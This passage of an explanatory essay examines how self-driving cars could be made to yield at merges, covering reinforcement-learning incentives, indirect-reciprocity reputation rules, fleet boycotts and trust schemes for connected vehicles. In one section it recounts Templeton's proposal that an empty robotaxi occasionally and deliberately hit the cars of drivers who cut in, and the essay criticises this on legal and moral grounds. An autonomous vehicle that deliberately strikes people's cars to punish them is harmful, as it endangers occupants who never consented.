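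*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) compared six kinds of fleet, from altruistic to malicious. Human commuters did slightly worse even when the fleet's reward was social. A malicious fleet could delay them noticeably, but only by delaying its own cars much more.

### Agents that pay one another

In all of these studies, engineers decide how much one agent should care about another. Agents could also learn to set incentives for each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues let each agent give rewards as well as receive them. An agent observes what the others do and decides how much to reward each of them. It then adjusts these rewards according to how they change the others' learning and whether that change benefits the giver. Each reward counts against the agent that gives it, so an agent can't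 reward everyone freely.

Researchers tried letting agents reward each other in a game called Cleanup, in which agents score by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each agent does better by leaving it to the others. During training, agents that collected apples learned to reward those that cleaned. They learned to give larger rewards for cleaning that removed waste than for attempts that missed, and by the end the rewards went only from harvesters to cleaners.

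At a merge, the car on the ramp would be the harvester and would reward another car for leaving a gap. This would resemble a cash trade, except that the car on the ramp would learn by trial and error how much to offer.

*D3C* (2020), which proposes a competing method, objects that to learn what to give, each agent needs access to every other agent's decision rules, gift rules and total reward. Two programs in one laboratory can share all that, but rival car companies would probably refuse. The paper also reports that ordinary selfish learners reached the best possible result in this simplified version of Cleanup, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that they failed. If that is right, the game was too easy to show that gifts were necessary. Driving on a motorway is also far more complex than collecting apples on a grid.

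*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen et al., 2022) proposes that learning agents sign binding contracts that set the transfers between them before they act. Suppose two cars expect to be on the ramp and on the main road equally often. They could agree that whichever refuses to open a gap must transfer 4 points to the other. A car on the main road then loses 4 points by refusing and 3 by yielding, so both cars yield. Over one turn in each position, each loses 3 points instead of the 12 it would have lost without the contract. Both have a reason to sign, and no points have to be transferred. But a car that is always on the main road would need something in return for signing.

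In a simulation, the program can enforce the contract, but on the road two operators would need a shared record of who yielded and a way to collect what they are owed. The contract would also have to use money, or something else an operator values, instead of points, because a car that has finished training no longer responds to points.

### Who would buy the polite car?

Suppose a considerate robotaxi gives way four times per trip, for 3 seconds each time. Over half a million trips a week, that adds up to about 1,700 hours. If a car takes in $30 an hour, the lost time costs the operator about $50,000 a week, or 10 cents a trip. An operator might well pay that for fewer complaints and a friendlier regulator. Schwarting and colleagues also cite an analysis in which human drivers had rear-ended the self-driving car in 57% of its crashes in California, often after it did something they had not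 expected. Driving more as people expect could therefore save an operator some repairs.

The passenger loses more if other drivers learn that the car always makes room. If it does so 40 times per trip, the passenger loses two minutes and a dollar. Schwarting and colleagues mention that the user could set the car's angle, but a passenger in a hurry would presumably turn it down to zero.

Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose two operators' cars meet at merges, each equally often on the ramp and on the main road. These are the seconds your car loses over one turn in each position:

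| | Rival yields | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 3 | 15 |
| You refuse | 0 | 12 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A rule that made every operator's cars yield would remove it, because no operator could gain an advantage by being less considerate than the others.

It would not bind human drivers, though. Robotaxis would still make room for people who don't do the same for them, and they compete for passengers with human taxi drivers as well as with one another. Human drivers can also cancel out the benefit. Wang and colleagues modelled a stretch of highway where cars join and leave, and drivers going straight through can stay in the outer lane or move over to avoid the disruption. In the model, self-driving cars choose lanes to reduce total delay, while human drivers choose whichever lane suits them. As the share of self-driving cars rises, total delay stays flat over wide ranges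 and falls only at certain thresholds.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 30 of 100 drivers would move over, and that delay would be lowest if 50 did. If 20 self-driving cars among the 100 move over, the inner lane fills up and 20 humans who would have moved decide to stay, so the total is still 30. Delay falls only when more than 30 considerate cars move over. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a rule for all operators might achieve little in its first years, while there are few self-driving cars.

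A regulator would also need a rule it could check. Requiring every company to train with an angle of at least 14 degrees would be simple, but nobody can read the angle off a finished network, and two companies could use the same formula with different simulators and get cars that drive differently. A standard for conduct would be better, such as yielding whenever it saves others at least four times as much time as the car loses. Each operator would still save 3 seconds per merge by falling short of that standard. Refusing to make room causes no crash and earns no ticket, so enforcing the standard would require a record of which cars make room.

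## How would a reputation system make considerate driving pay?

A record of which cars make room could help a regulator enforce a standard. Other cars could also consult it, and open gaps only for cars that make room themselves. A car that gave up 3 seconds today would then be more likely to get a gap that saves it 12 seconds tomorrow.

Human drivers can't rely on memory to reward or punish each other's driving. A commuter who merges with ten drivers a day, drawn at random from half a million, would wait about 137 years on average to meet a particular one again. Direct reciprocity is a weak incentive when repeat encounters are this rare, so the reward or penalty has to come from strangers.

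### Penalties from strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that people who keep changing partners can still sustain cooperation if cheating one person leads others to impose a penalty. In one of his examples, players know only what has happened to them. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that a player who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, which turns those players into defectors too and spreads the breakdown. A selfish player cooperates to avoid starting this spread.

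On the road, one driver who failed to notice a merging car could end courtesy across a whole city this way. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that collective penalties are no longer enough once a model allows for a little uncertainty about the other players. Communities then need penalties aimed at individuals, which require a lot of information and communication.

Kandori also studied communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that change systematically with their conduct. He proved that such a community can reach any outcome that benefits all its members. Online marketplaces work roughly like this. As Wolitzky describes, a buyer and a seller on eBay often trade only once, and the courts get involved only in the worst cases. But a seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating and may lose business from many others. Merging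 drivers are in a similar position, since they rarely meet again and a 12-second delay is too minor to take to court.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how much people have to know about one another for indirect reciprocity to succeed. Their program repeatedly picks two players at random. One, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Helping raises the donor's "image score" by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a minimum score and helps only those who reach it. Players who do well have more offspring, who inherit the same minimum.

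In one simulation run with 100 players, helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or higher and nobody else. Players averaged only 2.5 interactions per lifetime, so hardly anyone met the same partner twice.

Everyone in that run knew everyone else's score. In another version, with occasional random changes of strategy, only the recipient and about ten random onlookers saw what a donor did. Cooperative strategies then made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. This is discouraging for human drivers, because only a few strangers in a large city see any one discourteous act. Robotaxis are better placed because each car can share what it sees with the rest of its fleet.

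### Why the threshold is one in four

Suppose your car is on the ramp as often as on the main road. Other cars yield to it unless they have a record of it refusing a gap to the last car that needed one. Let *q* be the chance that the next car yours needs a gap from has your car's record.

If you yield, you lose 3 seconds. If you refuse, you save those 3 seconds, but with probability *q* the next car refuses you and you lose 12. Yielding therefore pays when

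*q* × 12 > 3, or *q* > 3/12 = 25%.

Nowak and Sigmund's main result is the condition *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance that others know your record, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is its benefit.

In their model, the car must also expect more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) future encounters on average, counting encounters in either position. With the merge's numbers, that is about 1.7 encounters if every other car knows its record, 3 if half do, and 11 if only 30% do. Even 11 encounters take a few days' driving at most, so cars in traffic would have enough of them.

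A bigger difficulty is that the others must refuse to help offenders. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. Players who refused to help offenders displaced the defectors. Then players who helped everybody spread by chance, because they did just as well while there was no one to refuse. Once they were common, defectors exploited them and took over again.

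A cautious robotaxi that makes room for everyone is like those indiscriminate helpers. It is pleasant to meet on the road, but it removes part of the penalty for driving rudely.

### Refusing an offender without becoming one

The flaw in image scoring is that a car lowers its own score when it penalises an inconsiderate car. Suppose car A never makes room and has a bad score. Car B refuses A a gap, as it is supposed to, and loses a point just as if it had refused a considerate car. Car C then sees B's low score and refuses B, so C loses a point as well.

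A selfish B would do better to let A in. Refusing saves B 3 seconds now, but if half of the other cars learn of the refusal, B later loses 6 seconds on average. If every car reasons like this, they all let A in anyway, and A has no reason to change.

Scores can also encourage cars to be only as considerate as they need to be to keep an acceptable score. Nowak and Sigmund tested strategies in which players took their own score into account when deciding whether to help. When everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy was to stop helping once a player's own score reached 1, and players helped in only 55% of interactions. An operator with a comfortable score might likewise stop yielding until the score began to matter again.

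The standing rule, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, repairs the first flaw by considering who was refused. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, explain that under this rule it is wrong to refuse a recipient in good standing, but not one in bad standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, proposed a harsher rule that also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps an offender. Applied to merges, these are the labels a car would get:

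| What the car does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to a considerate car | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a considerate car | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Yields to an offender | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses an offender | Bad | Good | Good |

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls the refusal in the last row "justified punishment". Under either of the two newer rules, B can refuse A and keep its good reputation. A can regain its own by making room for a considerate car.

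Stern judging also deals with the car that is kind to everyone, by giving it a bad label for helping A. On a real road, this would give operators a reason to make their cars refuse to give way to aggressive drivers, who are the most likely to force their way in and cause a crash.

A strategy combines a rule for labelling others with a rule for whom to help, and with two labels there are 4,096 possible combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched them all and found eight, now called the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable. All eight label a player good for helping a good player and bad for refusing to help one, but they differ in how they judge conduct towards bad players. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed, however, that everyone always agrees on who is good.

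### When cars disagree about who is good

Suppose your car slows down to let another in, but a truck blocks a passing robotaxi's view, and the robotaxi wrongly records that your car refused. Later, the robotaxi refuses to let your car in. Other cars that detect this have yours labelled good, so they label the robotaxi bad. Some of them then refuse to let the robotaxi in, and cars that still have the robotaxi labelled good label those cars bad.

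Hilbe and colleagues simulated how such mistakes affect the leading eight. Each of the 50 players kept private labels for all the others, saw 90% of the interactions and misread 5% of those. The player being helped gained five times what the helper gave up, close to the ratio of four in the merge. Players had three strategies to choose from (one of the leading eight, always helping and never helping) and could copy more successful players.

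Four of the eight rules, including the standing rule and stern judging, almost disappeared, and players who never helped made up over 99% of the population. Another rule survived half of the time, but only because its followers labelled everyone bad and helped nobody. Two others survived less than a third of the time.

The standing rule failed partly because it let offenders regain a good reputation by refusing to help each other. In a separate test with equal numbers of the three types, players using this rule gave a good reputation to 31% of those who never helped. Players using stern judging did so for 50%, no better than chance.

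Only one strategy, "consistent standing", did well, and it made up 89% of the population. It resembles stern judging, except that a player with a bad reputation can restore it by helping someone else with a bad reputation, rather than by refusing to help them. Even so, players cooperated less than 70% of the time once they misread more than 5% of what they saw.

Cars would probably misread more than that. To tell whether a car refused to make room, an observer has to judge whether it could have slowed down safely, perhaps with a van close behind it. People also disagree about what counts as rude. Templeton's 2020 essay, *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code*, lists the "Pittsburgh left", a left turn made ahead of oncoming traffic the moment the light goes green, among the bad habits that self-driving cars could end. Two readers replied that it helps everyone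 stuck behind the turning car, and one of them had always thought it was standard practice. If two fleets had different rules about this turn, each could label the other's cars as offenders even if neither had misread anything.

A shared register would prevent these disputes from spreading. In the older models described in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, a central authority updates each reputation and everybody adopts it. A mislabelled car then loses some favours, but the mistake doesn't cause conflict among the other cars. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, identified all the rules that stay stable under such public labels, including when players make various kinds of errors.

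Operators could also use a graded score, so that one misread merge would lower a car's score slightly instead of turning it from good to bad. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes later research which found that graded scores help cooperation evolve. For traffic, the evidence favours one shared register over separate blacklists, though a false report in it would mislead every car at once.

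### Templeton's boycott

Templeton's plan for the operators in a city resembles a shared register with a standing rule. The operators agree on a list of courtesies, such as leaving gaps for merging cars and taking turns where two lanes join. When a car notices an apparent breach, its operator uploads the recording. The operators then check whether the other car had a good reason, and they meet regularly to refine the rules. The cars don't need a radio link, because each can recognise the other's brand and apply the agreed rules.

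If a brand breaks the agreement, the participating fleets stop making room for its vehicles. They don't count one another's refusals as breaches, so a fleet doesn't damage its own reputation by imposing the penalty.

The plan would also let a car drive selfishly in an emergency and restore its reputation afterwards by proving that it had to. Someone with perhaps a year of good conduct could announce that they were in a hurry, and the fleets would move aside. This would work more like karma, because the person would then have to give way to others later.

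Templeton bases the boycott on tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then treating others as they treated you. Ezzat Elokda, who went on to study karma, commented under the essay that interactions in a whole population are much more complex than the textbook two-player game. The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues support him, because they involve disagreements about a third player, which can't arise when there are only two.

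### Number plates and deliberate bumps

Human drivers won't be at the operators' meetings, but fleets can recognise their cars by the number plates. The 2020 essay suggests that a fleet could record the plate of someone who repeatedly drives selfishly. Its cars would then yield to that driver only when the law required it, until the driver went online and promised to improve. Templeton thought that losing the goodwill of a single fleet would be enough to make a driver regret driving selfishly.

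In an earlier essay, *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, Templeton (2019) goes further. He worries that people will cut in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars always brake. He again wants fleets to remember offenders, by plate and perhaps by face, and to become less willing to yield to them. He also makes what he calls a radical proposal. Very rarely, an empty robotaxi with the right of way would brake enough to make injury unlikely, but still hit and dent the offender's car.

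This is a far stronger deterrent than it needs to be. Templeton mentions a chance of one in 100 and puts the cost of replacing a bumper at $1,000 to $2,000, so each attempt to cut in would cost the offender $10 to $20 on average. Saving 12 seconds is worth about 10 cents at $30 an hour, and a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough to bring the average cost roughly level with that.

Readers of the essay, none of whom claimed to be a legal authority, objected on legal grounds. One, FKA, argued that drivers everywhere have a duty to avoid a crash even when they are in the right, and cited the "last clear chance" doctrine, which can make a driver liable for a collision he could still have prevented. FKA also thought that hitting a car on purpose would be battery, and that teaching people better manners would be no defence. A human driver could claim to have braked too late, but a robotaxi's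 logs would show that it chose not to stop.

Templeton thought it was unclear how courts would treat this, and replied that the law might change to give robots the same benefit of the doubt as humans. That is hard to accept, because humans get the benefit of the doubt when nobody can tell whether they could have stopped, and the logs would remove that doubt.

The moral objections are at least as serious. FKA called it vigilante justice, with the company acting as judge and executioner. The other car might be carrying a child the robotaxi can't see, or someone frail enough to be hurt by a slight bump. Its driver might have made an honest mistake. Another reader, Richard Hershberger, pointed out that any deliberate collision risks causing a second one. Templeton answered that the robotaxi would hit the other car at bumper-car speed, only when no one was close behind, and would never hit a pedestrian.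 These limits would reduce the risk, but the people in the other car still wouldn't have agreed to it.

A penalty that doesn't involve a crash could deter just as well as one that does. FKA imagined undercover police riding in one robotaxi in 1,000 and fining offenders $10,000, an expected fine of $10 per offence. The 2019 essay suggests that operators could send prosecutors recordings of the worst offenders, and Templeton agreed in the comments that this would be preferable. But FKA warned that courts often throw out tickets based on a third party's video, and that the public might resent a company telling the police whom to charge.

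It is also unclear whether people need such strong deterrence. FKA expected robotaxis to lose only a few seconds now and then. Recordings of lane changes around Waymo's cars support that view so far, because they show no sign of bullying.

The exchange also exposed a weakness in the milder proposals. Templeton conceded that a car which never hits anyone can't completely deny other drivers a gap, because a driver who noses into it knows the robot will brake. FKA replied that a robot reacts faster than a human, so it can follow closely enough to leave no gap. But following closely to punish somebody is inconsiderate and puts the passengers of both cars at risk.

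### How many cars have to join the boycott?

High Scalability's *If Traffic is an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a blog post about cooperating cars among human drivers, raises the question of where the tipping point would be but doesn't estimate it. A rough estimate for the merge takes only a few lines.

Suppose a brand refuses to make room for anyone, and a share *s* of the cars it meets belong to participating fleets. Each time it is on the main road, it saves 3 seconds by refusing. Each time it is on the ramp, it loses 12 seconds if the other car is a participant, and everyone else treats it as before. Over one turn in each position, it saves 3 seconds and loses 12*s*. Cooperating pays only when

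12 × *s* > 3, or *s* > 25%.

Nowak and Sigmund derive a similar minimum for the share of players who refuse offenders. Over many rounds, this minimum approaches *c*/(*bq*), which is also 25% here if participants always know the brand's record.

This calculation assumes that the brand's cars are on the ramp as often as on the main road, that participants never let them in, and that human drivers don't retaliate. The brand must also care as much about later delays as about present ones, and a car that participants refuse must wait the full 12 seconds. The threshold is sensitive to several of these assumptions:

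| Assumption | Share of encounters needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 25% |
| Participants know the brand's record only 80% of the time | 31% |
| The brand is on the main road twice as often as on the ramp | 50% |
| A refused car can push its way in after 4 seconds | 75% |
| The courtesy costs 2 seconds and saves 60 | 3% |

The last row could describe letting a car out of a side street into a slow queue. Operators who want a boycott to work early should therefore start with courtesies that help others a lot and inconvenience the giver only slightly.

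Robotaxis make up far less than 25% of traffic. Waymo has a little over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Assuming that each drives as much as ten private cars and that the region has five million cars, Waymo accounts for about 0.25% of traffic there, a hundredth of the threshold and well below even the 3% in the last row. Robotaxis make up more of the traffic in central San Francisco, but surely not a quarter. For Waymo, the threat of punishment is even weaker, because the cars that would have to punish it belong to its smaller rivals.

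By the same arithmetic, a human driver who never lets anyone in loses more than he saves only if more than a quarter of the cars he needs a gap from recognise his number plate and refuse him in turn. Being refused by one fleet would hardly matter to him today.

### Brands that pick their victims

A brand can also defect selectively, by yielding to participating fleets but not to human drivers. Whether the participants penalise it for this depends on what they count as a breach.

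If participants count only how a brand treats *them*, the brand faces no penalty for how it treats human drivers. It still gains from being courteous to participants, however small their share of traffic, because refusing them saves 3 seconds and loses 12, and both happen only in encounters with participants. Two fleets could start such an arrangement immediately and their passengers would benefit, but everyone else would still wait on the ramp. This is close to the ganging up that Templeton wanted regulators to prevent.

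If the participants also punish discourtesy towards humans, the threshold is 25% again. Once they boycott a brand for refusing to yield to humans, it has no reason to yield to anyone, so it compares the 3 seconds it saves each time it refuses to yield with the 12 it loses each time a participant refuses to yield to it.

Participating cars could easily catch the brand. If it refused other cars a gap 10,000 times a day and participating cars saw one in 100 of those refusals, they would still record 100 a day. But they could do little about it while they made up such a small part of the traffic.

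A brand that dominates a city poses a different problem, because each of its cars loses less than a smaller rival's when the two brands refuse to give way to each other. Suppose all cars belong to two fleets, and the larger has 80% of them. Over one turn in each position, refusal leaves a car 9 seconds worse off if the other car belongs to the rival fleet, and no worse off otherwise. The large fleet's cars meet the rival's 20% of the time, so they lose 1.8 seconds on average. The small fleet's cars meet the rival's 80% of the time, so they lose 7.2 seconds.

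The large fleet would still save time by cooperating. But if the two fleets compete for passengers, it may gain more from slowing its rival's rides than it loses from delays to its own. The small fleet, knowing this, may put up with discourtesy rather than start a boycott. Fleets of equal size would lose the same amount in a boycott, which supports Templeton's caveat that the threat of one works on a fleet only while that fleet is not the majority on the road.

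A reputation could matter sooner if it affected something other than gaps. Kandori mentions licences as one kind of label, and a regulator can restrict a licence however few robotaxis there are. A city could also charge for each refusal to yield on a car's record. If time is worth $30 an hour, the 3 seconds a car saves by refusing are worth 2.5 cents, so a 3-cent charge would make yielding cheaper even for the only robotaxi in town, provided that somebody could count the refusals.

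## Can vehicles' reports about one another be trusted?

Counting refusals requires reliable reports of them. Researchers have designed reputation systems for vehicles since the early 2000s, but nearly all of these systems score a vehicle's messages rather than its driving.

These schemes are meant for connected vehicles, which warn one another by radio about crashes, ice or queues further along the road. Engineers call a network of such vehicles a vehicular ad hoc network, or VANET. A false warning can make other cars brake unnecessarily or take a detour, so the score has to predict whether a vehicle's next message will be true. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists measures researchers use to judge these schemes, such as the share of false messages detected and the time taken to detect a malicious vehicle. The score doesn't reflect how a vehicle treats others on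 the road, so a car that sent accurate warnings could have a perfect score even if it never let anyone merge.

A record of refused gaps would need many of the same features, including a lasting identity for each car, reports that nobody can forge, a rule for combining them and protection against false reports. It would also need a way to determine what happened, which is harder for a refused gap than for a blocked road.

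### From a crash to a score

*A Reputation-Based Announcement Scheme for VANETs* (Li, Malip and colleagues, 2012) proposes a central server that gives every vehicle a score from 0 to 1. If car A passes a crash, it broadcasts a warning with a digital signature, a code that only A's secret key can produce. It also attaches a certificate from the server showing A's score.

Car B, a few hundred metres behind, checks the signature and the score. In the paper's simulations, B relies on the warning if the score is at least 0.8. B reduces the score if the certificate is old, because otherwise A could keep showing a good score from before it started lying. When B reaches the place and can check the warning itself, it rates it 1 for true or 0 for false. It sends the rating to the server the next time it passes a roadside access point.

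The server first averages each reporter's ratings of A, giving recent ones more weight. If the rating period is 30 days, a rating from today has a weight of 30 and one from 20 days ago has a weight of 10. If B gave A a 0 twenty days ago and a 1 today, B's average is 30/40, or 0.75. The server then averages across reporters, so if three others gave A only 1s, A's score is 0.94. But once a set number of different vehicles have complained within the period, the score drops to 0 and the server stops issuing certificates to A. If that limit is three, a complaint from a third vehicle can take a car with 40 reporters from 0.95 to 0.

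The formula also makes trust easy to gain. A new car starts at 0, but one favourable report gives it an average rating of 1, which is a perfect score.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BARS*, use a more gradual rule with scores up to 100. Vehicles can dispute a warning, and a law enforcement authority decides who is right. An honest warning closes a fraction *r* of the gap between the sender's score and 100, while a forged one removes a fraction *d* of the score:

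honest: new score = old score + *r* × (100 − old score)

forged: new score = old score × (1 − *d*)

Both fractions are larger for more urgent warnings, in denser traffic and for the first vehicle to send the warning. The paper doesn't give values for its reward and penalty coefficients, so suppose that *r* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.5:

| What the car does | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | 80 |
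| Sends one honest warning | 81 |
| Sends one forged warning | 40.5 |
| Sends 10 more honest warnings | 64.4 |
| Sends another 12 honest warnings | 80.8 |

With these numbers, the car needs 22 honest warnings to recover from one lie. Receivers see the new score in the car's next certificate and can ignore its warnings until the score recovers. But Lu and colleagues tested the rule on only three vehicles, so their results don't show how many liars it can withstand.

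### Honest cars that condemn one another

Reports can be wrong even when nobody lies. Suppose car A correctly warns of a crash, and a tow truck then clears the road. Car B arrives a minute later, sees nothing and reports that A's warning was false.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *SAFE*, simulated this problem on an 8-kilometre stretch of highway where every vehicle was honest. After a hazard ended, more than half of the ratings in the next two rounds were negative, and the system blacklisted 20 honest vehicles. She then had vehicles keep listening to messages until they left the area and send a corrected report. This reduced the number of blacklisted vehicles to 6, but across her tests it required 2.3 to 5 times as many ratings. She ran each set-up only once, so the exact numbers may depend on the traffic in that run.

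Similarly, a car at a merge might refuse a gap because an ambulance is coming up behind it, and a witness that arrives two seconds later might see only the refusal.

Honest mistakes especially hurt busy cars under Li and colleagues' limit on complaints. If 1,000 vehicles report on a robotaxi in a month and 1% of them complain by mistake, it gets ten complaints. With a limit of three, its score drops to 0 despite 990 favourable reports. A limit on the share of reporters who complain, rather than the number, would be fairer.

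### How many liars can a scheme withstand?

A majority vote among witnesses can settle a dispute wrongly even when most vehicles are honest. If 20% of vehicles lie and three random vehicles witness an event, the liars are in the majority about 10% of the time. With five witnesses, this falls to about 6%. If half of all vehicles lie, the vote is no better than a coin toss, and above half, adding witnesses makes it worse. Liars who travel together can win votes with far smaller numbers, since three cars in a convoy can outvote two honest witnesses however many honest cars there are elsewhere in the city.

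Li and colleagues' scheme can fail sooner, because an honest car with a perfect score falls below the 0.8 threshold if more than a fifth of its reporters conspire against it. If the conspirators file enough complaints to reach the limit, their share of the reporters doesn't matter.

*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) tested a more elaborate system on simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 vehicles on the road. The vehicles share what their sensors detect, so a car can know what is behind a truck. A receiving car compares this data with what its own sensors detect, then votes for or against the sender, or doesn't vote if it can't check. Votes against a car can quickly make it "untrusted", so others ignore its data. A central authority bans it only after votes against it in two separate periods, each 20 seconds long in the simulations. Receivers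 also compare data from several trusted cars and reject the minority view.

The share of misbehaving vehicles ranged from 0.2% to 20%. In one set of Boston tests with 20% misbehaving, the system let through 0.27% of bad messages and blocked 2.8% of good ones. With 2% misbehaving, those figures fell to 0.04% and 0.29%. On average, the system banned a misbehaving vehicle in under 58 seconds. Keeping a long reputation record seems to help. In a separate comparison with 20% misbehaving, 0.38% of bad messages got through when the system relied on the majority view alone, compared with 0.002% with the reputation record.

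The system never broke down in these tests, but they covered less than 12 minutes of traffic, every vehicle had a radio, and no messages were lost. About half of the misbehaving vehicles only had faulty sensors, and the deliberate attackers voted honestly.

Claims that a scheme can withstand a majority of lying vehicles call for caution. Rathore and Griffith's *Leveraging Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Secure Reputation-based Communication in Connected Vehicles* describes an earlier scheme that reportedly withstood up to 60% malicious vehicles, with a worst-case accuracy of 74%. For comparison, if 60% of vehicles are malicious, a program that labels every vehicle malicious is right 60% of the time.

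A reputation system also has to identify saboteurs quickly. In *Reputation and Trust Approach for Security and Safety Assurance in Intersection Management System*, Chuprov, Viksnin and colleagues (2019) had cars at a junction treat another car as a saboteur once its reputation fell to 0.25. In a test with small physical models, a car's reputation was still 0.37 after 30 seconds and reached 0.11 after 41 seconds, by which time a real car would often have left the junction.

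### What it costs to stop cheating

The simplest attack is a false accusation. Li and colleagues count each reporter only once, however often it complains, so five liars among 100 reporters can lower a score by at most 0.05. The server also has to set the limit on complaints higher than the number of liars likely to work together, or they could get an honest car expelled. But a higher limit lets a car that sends false warnings deceive more vehicles before the server expels it. If one deceived vehicle in ten reports the false warning, the car can deceive about 30 vehicles under a limit of three, and about 110 under the limit of 11 needed to guard against ten conspirators.

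Another defence is to punish false accusers. *Evaluating Granularity in Markov Chain-Based Trust Models for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) simulated highly trusted vehicles falsely disputing a true warning. A roadside unit settled the disputes, and the accusers lost trust while the sender did not. This defence works only if the roadside unit can find out whether a disputed warning is true.

Punishing vehicles for rejected accusations can also deter honest reports. With the example numbers above, BARS gives a vehicle 2.5 points for a successful accusation and takes away 12.5 for one that the authority rejects. A vehicle trying to protect its score should report another only if it is more than 83% sure that the authority will agree. It may well be that sure about a forged crash warning, but probably not about a refusal to leave a gap.

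Asavisanu and colleagues instead limit how often a vehicle can accuse others. After voting against one car, it must wait longer than a ban lasts before voting against another. In a separate test in which all the malicious vehicles conspired to ban honest ones, the limit worked about equally well whether the attackers made up 5% or 50% of all vehicles. Honest vehicles returned from their bans before the attackers could vote again. But the limit would work badly for a reputation system based on driving, because a robotaxi that met 20 inconsiderate cars in a day could report only one of them.

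Liars can also praise one another. Under Li and colleagues' formula, one accomplice is enough to give a new car a perfect score. Asavisanu and colleagues let a vehicle vote for the same car only once in a set period (they suggest about a week). But under this limit, an honest car on quiet roads takes longer to earn trust because it meets few different vehicles.

A fleet could get round this limit without breaking any rule. If an operator has 1,200 cars in a region, each one could vote for the other 1,199 every week. The authority would have to ignore votes between cars of the same fleet. It should probably also treat a fleet's votes about outsiders as coming from one witness, since one company controls all the cars.

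In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to outvote or mislead honest participants. Someone with a laptop by the road could pose as 50 cars reporting the same jam. The usual defence is to give certificates only to real, registered vehicles. In Asavisanu and colleagues' system, the manufacturer vouches for each new vehicle, and the authority counts votes by each vehicle's real identity, whatever names it uses on the road. The drawback is that the authority knows every vehicle's real identity.

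A patient attacker can behave honestly until a lie is worth telling. Li and colleagues suggest requiring a higher score for more critical messages, but a patient attacker would have one. Asavisanu and colleagues keep past offences on record. In one of their examples, a car sent false data, stopped, and began to regain its reputation. About a minute later it attacked again, and the authority banned it as soon as another car detected the lie, because the first offence was still on its record. This limits a liar to few attacks, but the first can still succeed if no other car can contradict it. Keeping offences on record for longer would catch more of the patient liars, but it would also penalise more of the honest cars that have occasional sensor errors.

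This attack is less tempting at a merge, because a refusal saves only 3 seconds. An operator would gain more by making its cars considerate when traffic is light and using up the goodwill at rush hour.

All of these defences rely on witnesses to report, but reporting takes effort and mostly benefits others. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding vehicles that report often. *Secured and Cooperative Publish/Subscribe Scheme in Autonomous Vehicular Networks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) has vehicles pay for one another's sensor data according to its quality, and uses reputation to identify those that sell false data. Paying for reports of bad driving would need more care, because it would also reward invented reports.

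### Changing names to avoid tracking

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed one to ten times a second. They don't encrypt these messages, because every car nearby needs to read them. If a car always used the same identifier, anyone with enough radio receivers could follow its driver home, to work or to a hospital.

In North America, the Security Credential Management System gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates under different pseudonyms, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026). The vehicle signs its messages with one certificate for a while, then switches to another. Receivers can tell that a message came from an enrolled vehicle, but not which one.

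Changing names often fails to prevent tracking. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (Boualouache, Senouci and Moussaoui, 2017) cites a field experiment in which researchers tracked vehicles with 40% success using two listening stations and 90% using eight. If one name disappears and a new one appears a moment later in the next spot along the lane, both almost certainly belong to the same car. One remedy is for cars waiting at a red light to stop broadcasting and change names together, but nearby vehicles then receive no safety messages from them.

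A reputation system has to connect what a car did last week with what it does today. The usual compromise with privacy is to hide a car's identity from everyone except an authority. In BARS, one authority issues new certificates without learning which old one each replaces, and the law enforcement authority keeps the list of real identities. Other drivers and the issuer therefore can't connect a car's old and new certificates, but anyone who steals or misuses the list can identify the vehicle behind every message.

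The score can also identify a car. If only one car in the area has a score of 0.937, changing its name does little to hide it. The certificates in Asavisanu and colleagues' system reveal much less, because they record only whether a car is trusted or untrusted.

Another cryptographic solution, the anonymous credential, would let a car prove that its score is above 0.8 without revealing the score or the car's identity. Group signatures, one of the approaches that Boualouache and colleagues list, show that a member of a group signed a message without showing which member. Both make it easier for a car to use its reputation privately. Lowering a reputation privately is harder, because a complaint has to reach the right car's record and the offender has an incentive to prevent that. Designers therefore need either an authority that can identify the signer or a more complicated procedure that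 forces cars to accept complaints.

### Catching a car with valid papers

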